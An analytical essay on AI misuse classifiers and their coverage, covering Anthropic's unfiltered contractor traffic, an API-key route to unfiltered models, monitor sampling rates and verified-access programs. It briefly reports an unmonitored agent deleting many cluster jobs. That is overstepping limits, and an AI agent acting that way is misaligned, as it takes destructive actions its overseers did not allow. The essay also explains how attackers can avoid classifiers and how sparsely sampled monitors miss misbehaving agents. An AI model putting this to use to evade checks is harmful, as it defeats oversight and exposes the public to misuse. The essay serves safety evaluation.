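Anthropic uses outside vendors to supply people who talk to its models and rate the answers. The company disclosed on August 14 in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its biology classifiers had not covered this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with such safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the report at length, puts the totals at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors, and it acknowledged that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

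The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. If it had turned off only blocking, the classifiers would have worked as they do in a shadow deployment, and reviewers could have looked at the suspicious exchanges. Instead, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

Counting flags separately for each route into the models might have exposed the problem early, because a route with no flags would have stood out. Anthropic's December 2025 system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or roughly 200 a day. The true number could have been very different, but it should not have been zero, especially since some contractors were deliberately asking for dangerous material.

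### What the later review could have missed

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people sent during the gap, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

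This is fairly good evidence that contractors were not openly seeking help with weapons on a large scale. With no filter to evade, they had less reason to disguise dangerous requests, and Sonnet 5 should detect most undisguised ones.

The red-teaming transcripts leave more doubt. Anthropic thought that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role would also have an innocent explanation for asking dangerous questions. If 30 random transcripts out of 378 contain no misuse, the full set could still contain up to about 34 cases, at 95% confidence. Anthropic could remove the uncertainty from sampling by reading the other 348, but a reader may still be unable to tell an attacker from a genuine red-teamer.

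Sonnet 5 screened what people wrote, so it could have missed conversations where the requests looked harmless and only the answers were dangerous. It could also have missed someone who spread a project over many innocent-looking conversations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the review covered retained transcripts, so it could not find anything in conversations Anthropic no longer had. Such searches can also overlook entire batches of data. When Anthropic looked for break-ins that had occurred during its cyber tests, it found a fourth break-in only after discovering transcripts that its first scan had missed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

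Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the blog, the reasoning is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes this as a general claim, because an attacker may be stuck on one problem that a single answer could solve. The objection is sound for someone who already has most of the necessary skills. A novice would probably need help with many steps, so the short conversations are better evidence against meaningful help to novices.

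The discovery reduced Anthropic's confidence in its other safeguards more than it raised the company's estimate of harm from this gap. Anthropic wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its previous Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

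### Coverage and miss rate

A classifier's miss rate describes its mistakes on the exchanges it reads. Its coverage is the share of exchanges that it reads in the first place. If c is the share of all harmful exchanges that reach the classifier, and r is its recall on those, then the share that gets through is

1 − c × r.

| Harmful exchanges that reach the classifier | Recall on those | Harmful exchanges that get through |
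|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 6% |
| 50% | 95% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 99% | 50.5% |

The last two rows show that a better classifier barely helps if half of the harmful exchanges never reach it. This can happen even when the unchecked route carries only 1% of all traffic, because attackers who learn of the route will prefer it. Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had avoided the classifiers entirely rather than found a jailbreak that worked against them.

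Adversarial tests don't usually measure how much of the traffic a classifier checks. The hours that Anthropic's bounty hunters spent attacking its classifiers provide no evidence about a route on which those classifiers were switched off. UK AISI's testers found ways around OpenAI's moderation because they examined the whole product.

A few contractors also reached Anthropic's models by a second unfiltered route, exploiting a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to the models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology classifiers. An outside tip led Anthropic to discover this in April 2026, and it closed the route the same day. According to Mowshowitz, the company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

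A monitor may also check only part of the traffic. Anthropic runs separate monitors over its own staff's use of AI agents, mainly to catch agents that misbehave. According to the security blog, one of these monitors checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad exchanges it checks, but checks only 0.2% of them, catches 0.18% of all bad exchanges. If it sampled each exchange independently, it would have about a 17% chance of catching at least one in an incident with 100 bad exchanges. On a sensitive computing cluster, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned about it from the deletions.

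Checking coverage is much easier than measuring recall. A developer can test every route by sending a request that the classifier should block, then confirming that the system blocked and recorded it. Repeating the test after each change would catch a setting like the one on the contractor platforms. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

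Reviews done after a conversation also miss any exchanges that weren't stored. Anthropic has agreed not to store some business customers' exchanges. A live classifier can still block these customers' requests, but nobody can later search their exchanges for a pattern that only became visible over several weeks. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, which reduces privacy for customers who chose zero retention.

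### Biologists whose purpose nobody could establish

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company believes it is the first to publish such evidence from its own platform.

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grant application for work that would enhance the chikungunya virus | Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests |
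| Plans for adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers confined weeks of work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| Design of venom-based molecules that act on targets for paralysis and pain relief | A state-supported researcher built a catalog and a design system |
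| Redesign of toxins for a national program | The researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

All five involved people who got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries, so it had grounds to close their accounts whatever they were working on. But Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm.

That makes it hard to judge the classifier's decisions by the harm they prevented or allowed. Blocking the chikungunya application was a false positive if the project would have led to a vaccine, but correct if it would have led to a weapon. Opus 5 did help with the orthopoxvirus application, so the classifier either allowed harmless help or made a serious miss.

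Scoring a classifier against the developer's policy gives clearer answers, but the answers depend on the model. Blocking a legitimate virologist on Fable 5 follows Anthropic's rules. The rules for Opus 5 are looser on virology, so its classifier may have worked as designed when the model drafted the orthopoxvirus application. If so, a more accurate classifier would have made no difference.

The text alone could not have shown whether the chikungunya application was legitimate. Anthropic became more suspicious of it because civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute, and it learned much more by investigating the accounts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that developers will need "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy".

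Knowing what the user intends might not be enough to catch misuse either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A biologist in a similar program today could truthfully tell a chatbot that the work was for a vaccine.

A developer can still judge whether blocking such requests is a reasonable policy. If one in 1,000 applications like these would contribute to a weapon, Elkan's rule favors blocking them all when a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false block, even though 999 of the 1,000 blocks would be mistakes. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it can't be estimated from these five cases.

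The blocked chikungunya application also shows that a flag can be useful after the block. The flag led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other affected companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

### When a correct flag isn't enough

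On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, automated moderation had flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes OpenAI as crediting both automated tools and human investigations.

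Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the company's test was a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The attacker then kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

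This case would count as a success for the classifier, because it flagged an account that broke OpenAI's rules and belonged to a dangerous person. Any failures came later, when OpenAI chose not to tell the police and its ban didn't keep her off the service.

Blocking an answer about biological weapons may itself prevent harm, because the filter is meant to withhold information that an attacker needs. But someone who may be planning a shooting can carry it out without the chatbot. Their conversations matter mainly as evidence about them, and preventing the attack depends on what people do with that evidence.

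OpenAI's reviewers therefore also had to apply a threshold for referring users to the police, where mistakes do different harm than in blocking messages. Suppose 1,000 people a year write things as alarming as the attacker did, and one of them goes on to kill. Referring all of them would report the killer, but it would also bring the police to 999 people who would have hurt nobody, some of them fiction writers or people in distress. Without the real numbers, outsiders can't tell how unusual her account looked in June 2025. It is also unclear whether the police could have prevented the attack.

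OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police, the German broadcaster DW reported. The company had already changed its rules and said the new ones would have sent the case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). That is weak evidence that the new rules are better, because a company can always write a rule that covers a case it already knows about. Better evidence would be how many other people OpenAI refers to the police under the new rules, and how many of those the police consider dangerous.

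### Why known misses are a biased sample

Investigators find some kinds of misuse much more easily than others. Suppose a filter misses 100 open requests for harmful help and 100 well-disguised ones, and investigators later find half of the open ones but only 2% of the disguised ones. They will know of 52 misses, 50 of them open requests. A filter retrained on these cases would mostly get better at catching careless attackers. Anthropic regards overt malice as a sign that an attacker isn't very sophisticated.

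The bias can also distort conclusions about who misuses AI. Anthropic looks for people who evade its regional restrictions, whatever they ask about. A biologist in a permitted country who did the same research wouldn't break that rule and might go unnoticed. The five biology cases therefore can't show that this kind of research is more common in the countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

Companies also select which of the cases they detect to publish. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and says that they aren't typical. David Stiefel, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes in its *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that it is encouraging that the company detected and disrupted the attempts it describes. But Anthropic could only describe attempts it had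 detected, so the report can't show whether it caught nine in ten attempts or one in 100.

The misuse a company knows about depends on its detection methods. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the check takes little extra compute. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and that any earlier count of misses would therefore have left out.

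On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of those it labels high-priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any harm that the stronger classifier also misses.

Comparing the results of two detectors can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 60 cases of misuse, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's cases. If it also found half of all cases, there are 100 in total, and 20 are on neither list. Both detectors tend to find the obvious cases and miss the well-disguised ones, so the number both missed is probably higher than 20.

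The same caution applies when a company finds no misuse. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 65 days of the nine months the report covers. Anthropic may also have had too little time to catch anyone who misused it in August.

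## Who pays for each kind of error

The victims of a missed attack have usually never used the model, while wrongly blocking a request first hurts one of the developer's customers. Both errors also harm other people, as the table shows.

| Error | Who bears it | Kind of cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Blocked users | Lost time, weaker answers, sometimes a charge for the blocked request | Developers' admissions, benchmark scores, individual accounts |
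| False positive | Users who lose an account | Loss of the service, time spent on an appeal | Totals of reversed bans, not broken down by cause |
| False positive | Users who apply for looser filters | Identity documents, stored conversations, security work, waiting | Published access rules |
| False positive | Patients, and people who rely on insecure software | Later treatments and fixes | Plausible but unmeasured |
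| False positive | Developers | Lost customers, public criticism | One supplier's account of its customers, named critics |
| Miss | Victims of an attack | Death, injury, stolen money or data | Individual cases, no reliable total |
| Miss | Other users of the model | Suspended access, stricter filters | The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 |
| Miss | Developers | Government orders, lost revenue, possible lawsuits | US export controls on Fable 5 |

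### What a wrong block costs

In the earlier example, a service wrongly blocked 49,905 of its 100 million exchanges. If each block delayed the user by ten minutes, users would lose about 8,300 hours in total. Hardly anyone would notice if the blocks were spread evenly over millions of people, but if they affected only 1,000 researchers, each would lose a full working day.

A fallback saves some of that time but may give a weaker answer. Anthropic's benchmark scores give a rough idea of the difference, because its Fable and Mythos models are the same except for their safeguards. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though an Opus model took over when the filters intervened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows a gap of only 0.7 points between the next pair of models on a science benchmark, well within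 the margin of error Anthropic gave for that benchmark in earlier tests.

People in a few fields lose far more than these averages suggest. Nearly 50% of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to a target succeeded in the laboratory, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about two designs for each success instead of seven to ten. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scores nearly as well as Mythos 5.2 on a protein design test (82.6% against 85.1%). But a biologist without special access can't rely on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 for this work, because both send dual-use questions about molecular design to the older Opus 5. How much the biologist loses depends on how well Opus 5 does the task, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't include a score for that model.

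### What a miss costs

The harm from misses is much harder to add up, partly because most victims would never learn that an AI model had helped their attacker. A miss can also hurt the model's honest users. After Amazon reported its bypass, these users lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, then got a filter that flagged more harmless coding.

Both kinds of error harm developers. Over-blocking brought Anthropic public criticism and made some customers want to rely less on Claude. A reported miss led to the suspension, which caused Anthropic to lose business.

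But a developer's losses may not reflect the total harm. Victims may sue, but they can't recover more than the company has. If a company worth $100 billion contributed to a disaster costing $1 trillion, its owners would lose at most a tenth of that, so they have too little financial reason to prevent the worst cases. They may also have too little reason to allow useful research. Patients get most of the benefit of a new drug, while the AI developer would get much of the blame if the same model helped a poisoner. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

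### Checking the person instead of the question

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for security work, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added higher tiers for people who do more to prove that they work in cyber defense. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must show government ID and pass a know-your-customer check, similar to the one banks run on new customers. Since September 1, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or go back to ordinary access.

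Anthropic runs separate programs for security and biology. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and the Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology.

| Program | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and companies | Identity, plus evidence of defensive work for higher tiers | Fewer restrictions on security work, and more permissive models for some members |
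| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Photo ID, business details for organizations, type of work, login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming software flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | The same, plus proof of testing work, background checks and control of devices | Authorized attacks on systems, exploit development |
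| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | In-depth review with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences organizations | Whether the organization does legitimate life sciences research | Looser biology filters for internal research |

None of these programs removes every filter. One firm, Fintable, published its approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic no longer blocked basic penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses) by default on the firm's account, but it still blocked ransomware development and mass data theft. The approval covered only the uses the firm had described. Anthropic also warned that its filters might still block approved users' legitimate work, and gave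 them a form for reporting mistakes.

Applicants give up some privacy. They may have to show a passport and take a live selfie, and Anthropic's cyber program requires most members to let the company store their conversations so it can look for misuse. Conversations with Mythos models are usually stored for 30 days. Some organizations are exempt, but an independent researcher is unlikely to have negotiated an exemption. In Milli and colleagues' terms, these requirements are part of the social burden, because honest people have to meet them to get treatment they already deserve.

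### Who is left out

An independent security researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled she is. If she starts a testing firm, it can qualify with a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw, or with certain accreditations or memberships. Without any of these, the firm needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a reference or report from a client, so a new one-person firm can't meet these requirements.

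Approval doesn't automatically cover work for clients. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own instructions to the model. Small companies that rely on outside security products may therefore benefit less from the program than large companies with their own security teams.

Biologists have fewer ways to get access. Anthropic invites life sciences organizations to apply, so a student or amateur scientist has to rely on an institution that has joined. Even an established professor may have to wait. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for academic laboratories, but when the company announced it, researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models.

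OpenAI's biology programs are also for organizations. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. *Trusted access for biology research* requires organizations to explain who they are and what they intend to do.

Honest defenders can also be denied access because of their nationality or location, which better credentials can't fix. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations, though it planned to expand access abroad. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organizations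 that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI has tightened its rules for high-risk organizations and jurisdictions, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, an announcement by Yubico, which sells such passkeys.

### Approvals and waiting times

Outsiders can't calculate an approval rate from the published figures. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to extend its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, but a plan doesn't show how many were approved. Anthropic has announced the first participants' enrollment in its life sciences program without saying how many there were. In cybersecurity, it extended Project Glasswing, an earlier program for selected organizations, to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.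 Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models, so Glasswing's membership figures don't show how many ordinary applicants succeed either.

Anthropic has changed its target for deciding on cyber applications several times. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an older version of the rules, set a target of two business days. The earlier October version allowed seven business days for all applications. The latest rules set a target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but none for Specialized Access. They also say that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

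These are targets, so they don't show how long applicants actually wait. A tester hired for a two-week job could finish it before getting a decision on Red Team Access. To reduce the effect of the delay, Anthropic grants a lower tier, if the applicant qualifies, while it reviews the rest of the application. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

Administrative mistakes can also leave approved people without access. In the Claude Console, which developers use to manage their accounts, every administrator counts toward the user limit for Red Team and Specialized Access. An organization that exceeds its limit loses this access in every workspace until it removes someone. A security team could therefore lose its tools during an attack because a manager added a colleague and put the organization over the limit.

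### When an attacker has a verified account

Verification confirms who someone is, but an attacker can steal a verified user's account, and an applicant who seems honest can have bad intentions. Suppose 100 serious attackers try to misuse a model each year and its ordinary filter stops 95 of them. The developer then loosens the filter for 2,000 verified organizations, and each year other attackers gain control of an account at one in every 1,000 of these organizations. Two more attackers now get help from the model, so the yearly total rises from five to seven, or by 40%, while the 2,000 organizations have fewer requests wrongly blocked.

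Many of the security requirements are meant to make such theft harder. Until December 15, 2026, Anthropic allows Defense Access members to use API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, it won't allow API keys. OpenAI already requires phishing-resistant logins for individuals, and Anthropic will require them for all its cyber tiers by the same date. These logins make a stolen password of little use, but none of these measures stops an employee from misusing her own account.

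Monitoring may catch such an employee because the company knows who she is and can compare her requests with the work she described. It would work less well against a scientist in a state weapons program who has real credentials and a plausible project. A developer could measure part of this risk by hiring testers to apply for access using invented companies and false purposes. It could then publish how many got in and how long they kept access.

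### What affected people report

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed frustration. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

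Some groups also report more removals than others. In a 2021 survey study of US social media users by Haimson and colleagues, these groups were political conservatives, transgender people and Black people, though they lost different kinds of posts. Conservatives' removed posts included alleged hate speech and misinformation. Transgender users often lost posts that they said followed the rules, and Black users often lost posts about racism.

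These surveys measure what people think of a decision, and someone who disagrees with a removal hasn't necessarily suffered a false positive. The surveys also concern public posts. A scientist who can't finish an analysis may care less about fairness than about getting the work done, so the results are weak evidence of how much AI filters harm her.

The evidence from security workers is mostly a few individual accounts. A writer for the security website AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude's filter blocked an analysis of a computer worm until Anthropic approved the writer's organization, although "nothing about the worm changed." Verification clearly corrected a false positive in this case, but people whose applications failed, or who gave up and used another model, may be less likely to write about their experience.

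None of the evidence on AI filters discussed so far comes from a survey of scientists or security workers. Researchers could survey members of professional societies, rather than users of complaint forums, and ask how often filters blocked them, how many hours they lost, and whether they switched models, applied for access or abandoned the work. If 10% of 1,000 randomly chosen members had lost at least a day in the previous month, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The survey would still miss blocks that users didn't notice.

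### The case for wide margins

The argument for wide margins is that developers can reverse a wrong block but nobody can recall an engineered virus. A biologist whom Fable 5 blocked in June could use an Opus model immediately and might get access to a stronger one later. Since nobody can confidently estimate the harm of a miss, a developer should start with a strict filter and relax it as the evidence improves, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter.

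Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help they couldn't get elsewhere. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A precise filter may not be available yet. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no developer had built safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level hacking capabilities to everyone.

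But delays can also do permanent harm. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year and a filter delays it by a month, about 830 people die who would have lived. To save more lives than that on average, the filter would have to reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million by more than about one in 12,000. The small size of the required reduction helps the case for strict filters in biology, but it also makes the reduction impossible to measure directly.

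The case for a wide margin therefore depends on how much more it lowers the risk of catastrophe than a narrower filter would. A developer could get some evidence by having experts read a sample of the requests that only the wide filter blocks and judge how often answering them would have substantially helped a capable attacker. If the experts found almost no such requests in a large sample, and attackers could not easily disguise more dangerous requests to look like the ones in it, the wide margin would be hard to justify.

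### The case for narrow filters with verified access

Verifying users' identities gives the developer information that the text of a dual-use request lacks. Suppose one in 10,000 people asking dual-use questions is an attacker. If verification admits 80% of the honest people and 1% of the attackers, only about one in 800,000 verified users is an attacker. Under Elkan's rule, the developer could then use a much looser filter for verified users.

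Verification also makes it harder for banned users to return. OpenAI has moved toward this approach. Axios describes the company as focusing less on what its models can do and more on who can use their most sensitive capabilities.

The program's weakness is that 20% of honest applicants don't get in, and a larger number of honest people never apply. If these people are mostly employees who can ask a colleague for help, the loss is small. If they are mostly independent researchers and people in poorer countries, the program could widen the gap between them and large institutions, much as in the model of Hu and colleagues.

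So the main factual question is how well verification separates honest users from attackers, including attackers who steal an account. The 80% and 1% above are invented, and the real rates could be much worse. If verification admitted half of the honest users and 10% of the attackers, one in 50,000 verified users would be an attacker, which would justify far less loosening.

### The case for few filters

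The argument for having few filters is strongest in cybersecurity. A company's defenders often have to use the tools their employer has approved, while attackers can use stolen accounts or any model they can download. When a filter blocks one model's help, these defenders lose all of it, but attackers lose only the difference between that model and the next best one. Campbell and colleagues documented this loss in practice when models refused real defenders during a live competition.

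Defenders may also gain more than attackers from a capable model. An attacker can exploit a flaw until it is fixed, but a defender's fix protects everyone who installs it from every attacker who would use that flaw. OpenAI predicted in February that many developers would soon offer models with strong cyber capabilities, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Filters on commercial services can't stop misuse of open-weight models. Anthropic's finding that eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report supports the same argument.

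But attackers also benefit from newer models. In an Anthropic test of how well models rediscover known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. If the score is the share of flaws found, the newer model missed about half as many as the older one. An attacker who had to use the older model would be at a real disadvantage, though the test doesn't show how either compares with the best model available without filters.

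The case for few filters depends on how far the guarded model is ahead of other tools attackers can get, and for how long. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, a filter mostly hurts defenders. If the guarded model is six months ahead, defenders with verified access could use that time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar tools. The same lead would help defenders less in biology, where an attacker might need only one success and a new vaccine can take longer than six months to develop, test and distribute.
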